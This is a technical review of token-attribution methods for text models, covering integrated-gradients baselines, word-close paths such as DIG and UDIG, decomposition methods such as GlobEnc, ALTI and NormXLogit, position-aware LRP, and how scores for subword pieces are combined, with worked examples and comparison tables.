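Sundararajan and colleagues knew that their method used impossible inputs. One of their networks predicted whether a molecule would act on a biological target. Its input features marked types of atoms and bonds with ones and zeros, so scaling them down produced inputs that described no molecule. The researchers argue that the network can still process such inputs, because it treats them as continuous numbers and the scaled values stay between 0 and 1. They speculate that scaling up from the baseline switches on the network's units one after another and so explores the events that lead to the prediction.

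They also tried the method on an LSTM language model, multiplying the embeddings of ten words by a weight that rose from 0 to 1. In 19 of 20 texts, the probability of the next word started near zero, changed in the middle and was flat near the end. Most of the change in output therefore happens at the blends, so omitting them would leave out most of what the method measures. When the model predicted "than", plain gradients gave the preceding word "more" a score of −0.0009, while integrated gradients gave it 0.66.

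The training data do little to determine what a model should do at points that are not words. For example, a classifier that computes *u*·*v* and one that computes *u*²·*v* agree on every text if *u* and *v* are each 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent. But on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives the two words 1/2 each in the first classifier, and 2/3 and 1/3 in the second.

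*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) gives a reason to expect such arbitrariness in trained networks. Melamed and Caruana assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace of the input space and study the part of the gradient that points out of it. Training hardly affects this part, so it depends mostly on the random starting weights. They prove that, with high probability, this part is almost uncorrelated between two-layer networks with different starting weights. The subspace can be much smaller than the input space. For a film-review classifier with 32,000 input numbers, about 6,000 directions accounted for practically all the variation in the data.

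If the baseline and the text both lie in the subspace, the arbitrary part of the gradient doesn't affect the total of the integrated gradients scores, because it is perpendicular to the step between them. But the step for a single token, with all others held fixed, may lie outside the subspace. The arbitrary part can then add to one token's score and subtract the same amount from the rest, without violating completeness. This is a possible error whose frequency we can't infer from the argument, since real text fits a linear subspace only roughly.

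### What each baseline treats as absence

The baseline determines what the text is compared with. The usual choices stand for different kinds of absence:

- **Zero vector:** the word's embedding contributes nothing. Whether the model treats this as neutral depends on where the origin lies among the embeddings.
- **Padding token:** the position is filler outside the text. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, warns that training may never have adjusted this embedding, so it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others.
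- **Mask token:** there is a word here, but it is unknown. BERT learned to guess such words from their context, so after "dull but" it may expect something favourable even when "charming" is hidden.
- **Average embedding:** the position holds a typical word, although the average usually matches no actual word.

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on interpretability, also lists random text as a baseline, in which case the explanation contrasts the input with unrelated content.

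*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared the first four baselines on BERTAgent, a model based on RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on setting and reaching goals. The comparison used 300 integration steps and about 4,700 texts: tweets about COVID-19, sentences from film reviews, sentences from stories about verbal aggression, and very short tweets. The mask token was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three baselines were practically equal.

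Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector, partly because it usually brought the model's output closest to zero, so that the scores add up to nearly the whole output. A zero baseline can work even though RoBERTa, like BERT, normalises its embeddings first. If only the word's own embedding goes to zero, its position embedding remains, so the vector entering LayerNorm changes direction as well as length.

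The mask token did better in other experiments. Using it as the baseline greatly improved integrated gradients in Bastings and colleagues' search for planted words, and Enguehard found the same in deletion tests on sentiment classifiers. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, changing the baseline from padding to mask raised comprehensiveness on short film-review sentences (SST2) from 0.251 to 0.445. The studies differ in their models, tasks and tests. In their test, Aghababaei and colleagues removed the words with the largest absolute scores, including those that count against the prediction. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the best baseline for a new model is still unknown.

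An output near zero does not reliably identify a good baseline either. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) prefer the mask token because inputs of 25 to 100 mask tokens gave outputs between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.69 to 1.12 for padding. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so this advantage depends on input length. A review with equally strong praise and criticism can also have a raw output of zero, although it is far from empty.

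### Keeping the path close to words

Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG) keeps the baseline and changes the path. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, build a separate path for each token, starting at the word and working towards a padding token:

1. Look up the nearest neighbours of the current word in the embedding table.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. One version takes the neighbour with the most dimensions that already lie between the current word and the baseline. Another takes the neighbour that the next step would change least.
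3. Keep the anchor's values in those dimensions. In every other dimension, start from the current word's value and move it by 1/*m* of the distance to the baseline, where *m* is the number of steps.
4. Use the result as the next point on the path and the anchor as the next current word.
5. Once the path is complete, multiply the gradient at each point by the step to the next point, and add up the products.

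Suppose the path starts at "charming", the baseline is zero, *m* is 10 and the anchor is "pleasant", with an invented embedding of (−0.3, 0.7, 0.8, −0.2). Its third value, 0.8, is not between 0.6 and 0, so the method changes it to 0.54. The new point is close to "pleasant" but is not a word.

Sanyal and Ren added step 3 because they thought the sum could approximate the integral only if every dimension moved steadily in one direction. Enguehard points out that the approximation does not require this, so the anchors could have stayed real words. But even then, a continuous path between two words would have to cross the space between them, because an embedding table is a finite set of separate points. With large steps, the method can evaluate gradients near words, but it then assumes that each gradient holds across the whole gap. Small steps make this assumption safer but put most of the points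 between words again.

Sanyal and Ren's measurements show the conflict. Raising *m* increased DIG's completeness error because it lengthened the path instead of filling it in. Inserting midpoints between neighbouring points reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but worsened the log-odds score from −1.259 to −1.181. This score measures how far the log-probability of the predicted label changes after masking the top 20% of words, and lower is better.

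They tested DIG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three collections of English film reviews, and report that it beat the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. On DistilBERT and SST2, it reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. On RoBERTa the benefit was small or absent, and for the longer IMDB reviews comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.198. People who ranked highlighted sentences preferred DIG to integrated gradients, which is evidence that its explanations are more plausible to readers.

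It is less clear that closeness to words caused the improvement. The correlation between that distance and the log-odds score averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations. Sanyal and Ren also replaced the anchors with random words from the whole vocabulary. On DistilBERT and IMDB, the log-odds score was −0.446 for integrated gradients, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 for the best version of DIG, so random anchors produced about nine tenths of the improvement.

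The choice of anchors also makes the word scores depend on the coordinate system again, which summing the dimensions had avoided. For example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a word at (1, 1), step 3 leaves a possible anchor at (0.9, 0.1) unchanged because both of its values lie between 0 and 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the word is at (1.41, 0) and the anchor is at (0.71, −0.57). The anchor's second value no longer lies between those of the word and the baseline, so the method has to change the anchor. Two versions of a model with identical predictions can therefore get different paths and different word scores.

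### Spacing the steps evenly

Sinha Roy and Kundu object that a path from neighbour to neighbour can go far from both endpoints, and that its points can cluster together. Their variant, UDIG, first places equally spaced points on the straight line between the endpoints, then looks for an anchor near each point. It chooses and adjusts the anchors as DIG does. They also replace the padding baseline with the mask token.

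They used BERT and DistilBERT on the same three review collections, and BERT on a question-answering task. UDIG had the best or tied for the best comprehensiveness in every test. For question answering, its lead over integrated gradients was small (0.742 against 0.732 for the start of the answer).

This comparison changes the path and the baseline together. On SST2, their figures for integrated gradients are identical to those of Sanyal and Ren, who used padding as the baseline. Enguehard ran integrated gradients and DIG with both baselines, so the two changes can be separated. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) on DistilBERT. It also includes Enguehard's own method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, which moves one word at a time.

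| Method | Baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Padding | 0.251 | 0.186 | 0.208 |
| DIG | Padding | 0.310 | 0.297 | 0.257 |
| Integrated gradients | Mask | 0.445 | 0.534 | 0.341 |
| DIG | Mask | 0.384 | 0.304 | 0.273 |
| UDIG | Mask | 0.389 | 0.365 | 0.273 |
| Sequential | Padding | 0.466 | 0.585 | 0.378 |
| Sequential | Mask | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.331 |

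With the mask token as the baseline, the straight line does better in all three collections than both paths that stay close to words. This is also true on BERT. UDIG is clearly ahead of DIG only on IMDB, where Sinha Roy and Kundu used a smaller sample of about 650 reviews. The UDIG figures come from a different paper, so small differences mean little. The deletion test appears to be the same for both baselines, because gradient times input, which needs no baseline, scores 0.112 on SST2 in both of Enguehard's experiments.

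Enguehard concludes that the discrete nature of the embedding space may matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed. UDIG, which stays close to words, takes six times as long as integrated gradients with the same number of steps. Its median completeness error on the review collections was between 15% and 31%, so its scores often leave a substantial part of the change in output unexplained. Bau Lab nevertheless recommends UDIG for text and rates it as more accurate than integrated gradients.

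All these language experiments used BERT and its close relatives. Models that generate text one token at a time, such as GPT-2, usually have no mask token, so they can't use the baseline that worked best in the table. Enguehard suggests padding for such models, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or the zero vector.

### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's objection to integrated gradients and DIG is that they move all the words at once, which can turn the sentence into one with a different meaning. Sequential Integrated Gradients handles each word separately:

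1. Replace word *i* with the mask token and leave all other words as they are. Call this text $\bar{x}^{\,i}$.
2. Apply integrated gradients to position *i* alone, moving its vector in a straight line from the mask embedding to the word's embedding.
3. Sum the resulting scores over the dimensions.
4. Repeat this for every word, then divide all the word scores by their norm.

With the mask baseline, the method had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were RoBERTa on IMDB and DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes. The method was also less sensitive to the choice between mask and padding, although for RoBERTa on IMDB its score fell from 0.404 with the mask token to 0.291 with padding.

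The word scores, however, do not require a path at all. Let $F_i(e)$ be the output when position *i* contains the vector *e* and everything else stays fixed. For any smooth path $e(t)$ from the mask embedding to the word's embedding,

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = \int_0^1 \nabla F_i(e(t)) \cdot e'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F_i(e(t))\,dt = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{\,i}).$$

The right-hand side of the equality is occlusion with the mask token as the replacement. Enguehard states the equality as a form of completeness for each word but does not include occlusion among the methods compared.

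Step 4 does not change this, because the formula divides every score in a text by the same positive number. The signs and ranking stay the same, and the deletion tests use only the ranking. Apart from numerical error, the experiments therefore measured how well occlusion works. On BERT and SST2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.373 with 10 steps to 0.392 with 50, as the numerical integral came closer to the difference between the two outputs. For a text of 25 tokens, 50 steps require 1,250 gradients, whereas occlusion requires 26 runs of the model and no gradients. The extra work splits each word's score among its dimensions, and this split does depend on the path and the coordinates.

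Like occlusion, the method gives each word a score of 1 in the *u*·*v* example before normalisation, so the total is too high. But the scores stay the same if the classifier computes *u*²·*v* instead. When the replacement is a real token, the scores depend only on outputs for real sequences of tokens, so the model's behaviour between words doesn't affect them.

The reduction also shows that if a model's output stays the same when two words swap places, those words must get the same score whenever they are identical. Masking either one leaves the same two tokens in a different order, so the output falls by the same amount. Enguehard's appendix incorrectly states that their scores can differ.

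Occlusion has an advantage in these tests when few words are removed. If 20% of a text is a single word, the method that scores best is the one that picks the word whose removal lowers the output most, and occlusion measures that drop directly. The results of Aghababaei and colleagues fit this explanation. On BERTAgent with a zero baseline, the sequential method improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens, where 20% is one or two tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for integrated gradients. Aghababaei and colleagues rejected it as too slow, but computing the same word scores directly would have saved nearly all of that time.

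### Paths through observed data

Even when each token stays close to a real word, the combination can still be unrealistic because the tokens change independently. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) addresses this problem for genetic data. Its model predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. For each variant, a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the alternative form, and the model looks up a learned embedding for that number. This works like a word embedding table with three entries per position.

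Their method takes its path from the people in the training data:

1. Connect each person to the five others whose genotypes differ from theirs at the fewest variants.
2. Choose a healthy person as the baseline and find the shortest route through these connections to the person whose prediction needs explaining. Wherever the two endpoints have the same variant, everyone on the route must have it too.
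3. Integrate the gradient along straight lines between the embeddings of successive people, and add up the results for each variant.
4. Average the scores over several baselines and routes.

The segments join end to end, so the scores add up to the difference in output between the explained person and the baseline. Points inside each segment are still blends, but each segment covers a shorter distance than the straight path. The gradient had an average length of 1.12 on these paths, compared with 2.81 on the straight path, and varied much less from step to step. The two rankings of the variants had a correlation of only 0.41, so the choice of path changed the explanation considerably.

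The table's deletion score comes from the real data and measures how quickly the prediction falls as the test resets the top variants, so lower is better. The other columns measure how well each method finds 30 planted causes in simulated data from 2,000 people. On these columns, a perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.018.

| Method | Deletion | Interacting causes | Additive causes |
|---|---|---|---|
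| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| DIG | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| One variant at a time | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Kernel SHAP with observed genotypes | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Observed path | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The methods perform almost equally when the causes are additive, as expected from the path argument, but differ when the causes interact. On the real data, the observed path is hardly better than changing one variant at a time. With only 200 simulated people, close to the 217 in the real data, the observed path's score for interacting causes falls to 0.19. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore caution against treating the top variants in the real data as causes.

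The method would be hard to transfer to text. In the genetic data, a person differed on average from their nearest neighbour at 198 variants and from the baseline at 612. Two film reviews of the same length usually have different words in nearly every position, so the nearest review would probably be almost as far away as any baseline. The route would then be little better than a straight line.

Niwarthana and colleagues also concede that networks with the same function but different embeddings can get different scores, a limitation they attribute to embedding-space methods in general. The papers on DIG, UDIG and Sequential Integrated Gradients all claim the opposite property, implementation invariance. Which claim holds depends on what counts as the same function. If two networks agree at every point of the same embedding space, their gradients and scores are also the same. If they agree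 only on real texts, as *u*·*v* and *u*²·*v* do, a path between words can pass through points where they differ, so their scores can differ too. Sequential Integrated Gradients avoids this problem for word scores when its baseline is a real token, because each word score is then a difference between outputs that both networks share.

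## Context, position and subword pieces in transformers

Each row of numbers at a transformer's input belongs to one token, but every layer then mixes information from other tokens into each vector. A classifier usually reads only one vector from the last layer, such as the one BERT computes for a special classification token, and scores on its dimensions don't belong to any single token. Even at the input, a row may not correspond exactly to a word, because it may contain the token's position as well as its identity, and the token may be only a piece of a word.

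### Splitting a mixed vector by its sources

An attention layer computes a new vector for token *i* from the vectors $x_j$ of the tokens it attends to. With a single attention head, the layer computes

$$x_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token *i* pays to token *j* and *W* is a matrix of weights. In BERT, LayerNorm comes next. If one holds its standard deviation *σ* fixed, one can apply it to each term separately, so the output is

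$$y_i = \sum_j t_{ij} + c.$$

The contribution vector $t_{ij}$ contains everything that came from $x_j$, and *c* contains constants that don't come from any token. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues published this decomposition in 2021, and several later methods build on it.

The equation is exact, but it treats the attention weights and *σ* as fixed, even though they also depend on the tokens. If "not" affects the output mainly by making the model attend to "funny", the contribution vector of "not" doesn't include that effect.

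Each contribution vector still has *d* numbers, so the user again needs to reduce it to a single score. Suppose the final vector for "dull but charming" is (4.5, 2.5), and a linear classifier with weights (−1, 1) gives an output of −2 for "favourable". The table shows three ways to turn invented contribution vectors into scores.

| Token | Contribution vector | L2 norm | Share by distance | Effect on the class |
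|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (3, −2) | 3.61 | 0.25 | −5 |
| but | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0 |
| charming | (1, 4) | 4.12 | 0.50 | +3 |

### Norms, distances and class outputs

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) uses the L2 norm. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward network, which applies a nonlinear function to every token's vector. A nonlinear function of a sum doesn't split into separate terms, so *GlobEnc* leaves this network out, except for its effect on *σ*.

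GlobEnc then combines the layers with attention rollout, which multiplies the shares along each path through the layers and adds up the results. If 60% of the classification vector comes from position A in the second layer, and 50% of the vector at A comes from "dull" in the first, this path adds 0.30 to the score for "dull". Because GlobEnc has already replaced the vectors with their norms, opposite effects that arrive along two paths add up instead of cancelling.

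The table gives the rank correlation between these scores and the L2 norm of gradient times input on BERT, for film-review sentences (SST2), inference and hate speech.

| What the scores take into account | SST2 | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Norms of the attended vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Also the token's own vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
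| Also the first LayerNorm | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Also the second LayerNorm (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Modarressi and colleagues treat this correlation as a measure of faithfulness, but the reference scores are themselves attributions reduced by a norm. The table therefore shows which parts of a layer make the two kinds of score agree, without showing that either kind is correct.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, raise two objections to norms. A norm ignores the direction of a contribution vector, and squaring gives too much weight to the few coordinates with extreme values. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each contribution vector is to the output, using the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences):

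$$c_{ij} \propto \max\bigl(0,\; \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij}\rVert_1\bigr).$$

It scales the results to add up to 1 and combines the layers by rollout.

A coordinate of $t_{ij}$ counts as positive when it has the same sign as the output and negative when it has the opposite sign, with a correction when it overshoots. In the toy example, the 3 and −2 of "dull" add up to 1, as do the 0.5 and 0.5 of "but", so the longer vector gets no more credit than the shorter one. The result also depends on the axes. Rotating them until the first lies along (4.5, 2.5) leaves all three norms unchanged, but the shares change from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 to 0, 1 and 0, so "but" gets all the credit.

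ALTI nevertheless did best in Ferrando and colleagues' deletion tests. The table gives comprehensiveness scores on BERT (higher is better). The last task is to decide whether a hidden verb is singular or plural.

| Method | SST2 | Yelp | IMDB | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.204 | 0.083 | 0.192 | 0.284 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
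| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

On SST2, ALTI also had the best results for RoBERTa and DistilBERT. On these tasks, GlobEnc outperformed integrated gradients only on Yelp, despite its high correlation with a gradient method. The same experiments include a "mean" of gradient times input that averages absolute values, so positive and negative products can't cancel. Unlike the mean in earlier studies, it scores about as well as the norm (0.207 against 0.199 on SST2).

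Both methods score tokens by what went into the final vector, regardless of how the classifier uses it, so a token gets the same score for "favourable" as for "unfavourable". DecompX (Modarressi and others, 2023) uses an approximation to split the feed-forward network's activation function and passes the contribution vectors from layer to layer, which makes rollout unnecessary, according to *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025).

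If the contributions are kept as vectors up to the last layer, the classifier's weights can reduce each one to a single score. In the toy example, multiplying each contribution vector by these weights gives −5, 0 and +3. The scores are signed, add up to the output of −2, and stay the same if the vectors and the weights are rotated together. They also give "dull" the largest effect, whereas the norm ranks "charming" first. In a real network, the scores are only as accurate as the approximations used to carry the vectors through the layers.

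### NormXLogit

Abbasi and colleagues avoid the decomposition altogether. For each token, they proceed as follows:

1. Take the vector at the token's own position in the last layer.
2. Pass it to the classifier in place of the vector that the classifier normally reads, and record the output for the predicted class.
3. Multiply this output by the L2 norm of the token's input embedding.

They argue that a token's last-layer vector still mostly represents that token, because each layer preserves more of the token's own vector than it mixes in from others. The third step relies on an earlier finding that rarer, more informative words tend to have longer embedding vectors.

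The table gives comprehensiveness. The LLaMA 2 model has 7 billion parameters. DecompX has results only for BERT because it is designed specifically for that kind of architecture.

| Scores | SST2, LLaMA 2 | SST2, DeBERTa | SST2, BERT | Inference, LLaMA 2 | Inference, DeBERTa | Inference, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.256 | 0.266 | 0.245 | 0.421 | 0.445 | 0.361 |
| Integrated gradients, L1 norm | 0.220 | 0.346 | 0.367 | 0.448 | 0.571 | 0.466 |
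| Embedding length | 0.299 | 0.360 | 0.311 | 0.420 | 0.473 | 0.393 |
| Class output alone | 0.341 | 0.377 | 0.364 | 0.518 | 0.548 | 0.566 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.386 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.566 | 0.556 |
| DecompX | – | – | 0.574 | – | – | 0.585 |

On BERT, DecompX is clearly better than NormXLogit on SST2 and slightly better on inference. On LLaMA 2, nearly all of NormXLogit's advantage comes from the class output, since multiplying by the embedding length changes almost nothing. All three gradient methods compared did worse than a random order with LLaMA 2 on SST2, so norms that work well on BERT do not work well on every larger model.

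LLaMA 2 also exposes a weakness of the method. In such a model, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the class output at the first word and the length of its embedding are the same whatever follows. For example, "dull" gets the same score for "favourable" in "dull but charming" as in "dull and tedious".

Multiplying a token's class output by the length of its embedding creates another problem. Adding 2 to the outputs of all classes doesn't change the model's probabilities, but it can reverse the order of two tokens' scores. Suppose one token has a class output of 3 and an embedding of length 1, and another has a class output of 1 and an embedding of length 2. Their scores go from 3 and 2 to 5 and 6. Scoring the difference between two classes' outputs would avoid this.

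### Layer-wise Target Propagation

A language model scores a candidate next token by taking the dot product of its last vector with a stored vector for that candidate. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use this stored vector as a target and carry it backwards through the network:

1. Run the model once and store the attention weights, activations and normalising factors.
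2. Keep these values fixed and move the target back one layer at a time. At each position, this produces a vector whose dot product with the vector there estimates that position's effect on the output.
3. At the input, take the dot product of the resulting target with each token's embedding.

The last step sums over dimensions as gradient times input does, but with the propagated target in place of the gradient. The method differs mainly in how it propagates that target. It treats the normalising factor as a constant, which avoids the cancellation that makes the ordinary dot product vanish when embeddings enter LayerNorm directly. It also corrects for products, where gradient times input counts the whole output once for each factor. Jantsch and colleagues multiply the paths through these factors by weights that add up to 1. In attention, the vectors that carry the content get half the weight,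 and the queries and keys, which determine where the model attends, get a quarter each.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing embeddings with zero vectors. The table gives, in percentage points, the probability of the correct answer when only the top tokens remain minus the probability when only those tokens are missing. Both probabilities are averaged over different numbers of tokens, and a higher difference is better.

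| Method | Factual completions | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The lead is large for film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, but small for questions about a passage, where average attention does nearly as well. DePass, the other decomposition method in the comparison, reached 59.16 on those questions but took 5,452 seconds, compared with 129 for the new method. Jantsch and colleagues report one result per attribution method, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the dot product from that of the modified gradient.

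The method's scores are not complete, meaning they do not add up to the model's output score. The normalised gap between their total and the output score was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. If the gap is normalised by dividing it by the output score, scores that add up to almost nothing would give a value near 1. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to their approximation of the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights.

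### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, object that a gradient can be near zero even when a larger change to a token would affect the output. Their score for token *i* combines three quantities:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ uses rollout and L1 norms to measure how much of the token's information reaches the position where the model predicts. $S_i$ uses an L1 norm to measure the curvature of the target's log-probability around the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token, which measures how much the whole probability distribution changes. The weights *β* and *γ* are both 0.5 by default. None of the quantities can be negative, so the score shows how strongly a token matters but not whether it favours the prediction.

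The formula for $S_i$ uses only the curvature within one token's own dimensions. If the log-probability were *u*·*v*, with *u* from one word and *v* from another, this curvature would be zero for both words, even though the output consists entirely of their interaction. The curvature also depends on the scale of the embeddings. In an equivalent model with embeddings ten times as long, $S_i$ would be a hundred times smaller and $I_i$ would not change, so giving the two scores equal weights doesn't give them equal influence.

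Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on GPT-J 6B, Phi-3-Medium, Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-3B. Their main tests alter the text according to the explanation scores, which can favour methods without negative scores. On a task where distracting sentences separate related words, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J on a measure similar to comprehensiveness, against 2.05 for the best of the nine other methods. The results were similar on Phi-3 (10.8 against 2.15) and Llama (9.9 against 1.55).

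Another test puts an irrelevant story before a passage that contains the answer to a question. The result is the share of the scores on the relevant words in the passage minus the share on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, and the next best method between 3.35 and 3.78. But the paper states that the scores add up to 1 over the text, which would limit the result to at most 1, so the reported values must come from some other calculation. The labels came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the paper calls them human annotations in its results table.

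### Scores that belong to a position

BERT adds a position vector *p* to each word embedding *e*, and the layers process only their sum, *z* = *e* + *p*. An attribution computed at *z* therefore includes some of the position's effect. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers ignore this effect.

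LRP starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each layer divides the "relevance" it receives among its inputs, and the rules aim to keep the total the same, a property called conservation. For an addition, the usual rule splits the relevance in each dimension in proportion to the two values:

$$R(e) = \frac{e}{e+p}\,R(z), \qquad R(p) = \frac{p}{e+p}\,R(z).$$

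A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose the word embedding of "charming" has the value 0.9 in one dimension, its position vector has 0.3, and the relevance of their sum is 0.8. Splitting the relevance in proportion to these values gives the word 0.6 and the position 0.2. An explanation that keeps only the word's part leaves out the position's 0.2.

If the earlier rules conserve relevance, the total at the first layer is the sum of all *R*(*e*) and all *R*(*p*). Dropping the position terms changes this total unless they add up to zero. We cannot tell from the change in the total whether the words are ranked in the wrong order.

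Adding the two parts also keeps the score the same when one vector is added to every word embedding and subtracted from every position vector, because the sum depends only on *z*. This shift changes each part, so the size of the position's part alone has no fixed meaning. Bakish and colleagues measured the position's part at 17%, 22% and 9% of the relevance in three sizes of DeiT, an image model with added position vectors, but an equivalent version of each model could have a different percentage.

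Combining the parts does not fix gradient times input on BERT, because a word's score cancels the score for its position and sentence marker. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of explanation methods for scanned documents, found a similar pattern with integrated gradients on LayoutLMv3, which adds vectors for a token's text, its place in the sequence and its place on the page. In a budget document, some tokens had strongly positive text scores and negative layout scores that almost cancelled. LayerNorm could cause this, but the derivation for BERT does not apply exactly because the study did not use a zero baseline for every part.

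Which score to report depends on the question. Replacing "charming" with another word leaves the position unchanged, so a score for comparing words should include only the word's part, measured against a baseline embedding. Removing the token removes both the word and its position, so a score for the effect of removal should include both parts.

### Rotary positions

Many current language models, including the LLaMA family, encode position in their attention layers rather than in a vector added to the embedding. Each layer rotates the queries and keys, the vectors it compares to set the attention weights, by angles that grow with the token's position, so the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens. The input embedding contains only the token's identity. Relevance at the input therefore does not have to be split between *e* and *p*, and the argument about lost relevance no longer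 applies in that form.

Bakish and colleagues assign relevance to the rotations instead. In every layer, a token's position gets half the relevance of its rotated query and half that of its rotated key. They prove that the total stays the same if each matrix multiplication divides relevance evenly among its factors. For the final token scores, however, they add up only the positive values, so the scores they report don't generally preserve the total either.

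To show why positions need a score, Bakish and colleagues construct a small two-token model whose output depends only on the tokens' positions. Older rules give both tokens a score of zero, which the researchers call unfaithful. But any two words would produce the same output in this model, so zero is the correct score for the words. The example supports reporting a separate position score more than adding that score to the word's.

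All their text experiments use LLaMA models with rotary positions. The table gives the area under an error curve from one of their two perturbation tests, where lower is better. The first three rows use IMDB reviews.

| Model and task | Older LRP rules | Position part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, compressed | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| Tiny-LLaMA | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
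| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, next token | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 |

The full method, which combines both parts, beats the older rules in every comparison in this table. The paper claims that the full method achieves a 51% gain on Tiny-LLaMA, but that is the gain from the position part alone, and the full method's gain is 39%. In the other perturbation test, the full method was slightly worse than the older rules on Tiny-LLaMA by the same measure (4.08 against 4.03).

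The "position" scores alone explain the predictions well. The queries and keys that determine these scores come from the words, so the scores also reflect which words the model compares with each other. The good results could therefore mean that relevance passing through the attention weights is informative, even if position matters little.

The image experiments on DeiT test the original argument more directly, because DeiT does add position vectors. When the test removed the least relevant patches first, including positions improved the score for the predicted class by an average of 3.97 points across three model sizes. When it removed the most relevant patches first, including positions made the result worse in three of six comparisons.

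### Words in several pieces

Once every token has a score, a word split into several tokens needs another reduction to combine their scores into one. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unconvincing" into "un", "convinc" and "ing", which score −0.9, +0.5 and −0.2 for "favourable", and the single-token word "dull" scores −0.5.

| Rule | unconvincing | dull |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Mean | −0.2 | −0.5 |
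| Maximum | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Largest absolute value, with its sign | −0.9 | −0.5 |

The mean makes "dull" more important than "unconvincing", while the sum makes it slightly less important. The ordinary maximum makes "unconvincing" count in favour of the review, because it selects the word's only piece with a positive score.

The number of pieces affects each rule differently. The next table compares the typical absolute score of a three-piece word with that of a one-piece word in three simple cases. The first case assumes independent scores that follow a bell curve around zero.

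| Scores of the three pieces | Sum | Mean | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random noise | 1.73 times | 0.58 times | 1.66 times |
| Each equal to the one-piece word's score | 3 times | 1 time | 1 time |
| One effect divided evenly | 1 time | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Summing the piece scores makes long words look too important when the scores are noisy or repeated. Averaging them makes long words look less important than they are when the pieces share a single effect. Taking the largest score overstates the importance of long words when scores are noisy and understates it when the pieces share an effect. Rare words and names usually have more pieces than common words, so any of these biases can be mistaken for a pattern in what the model relies on.

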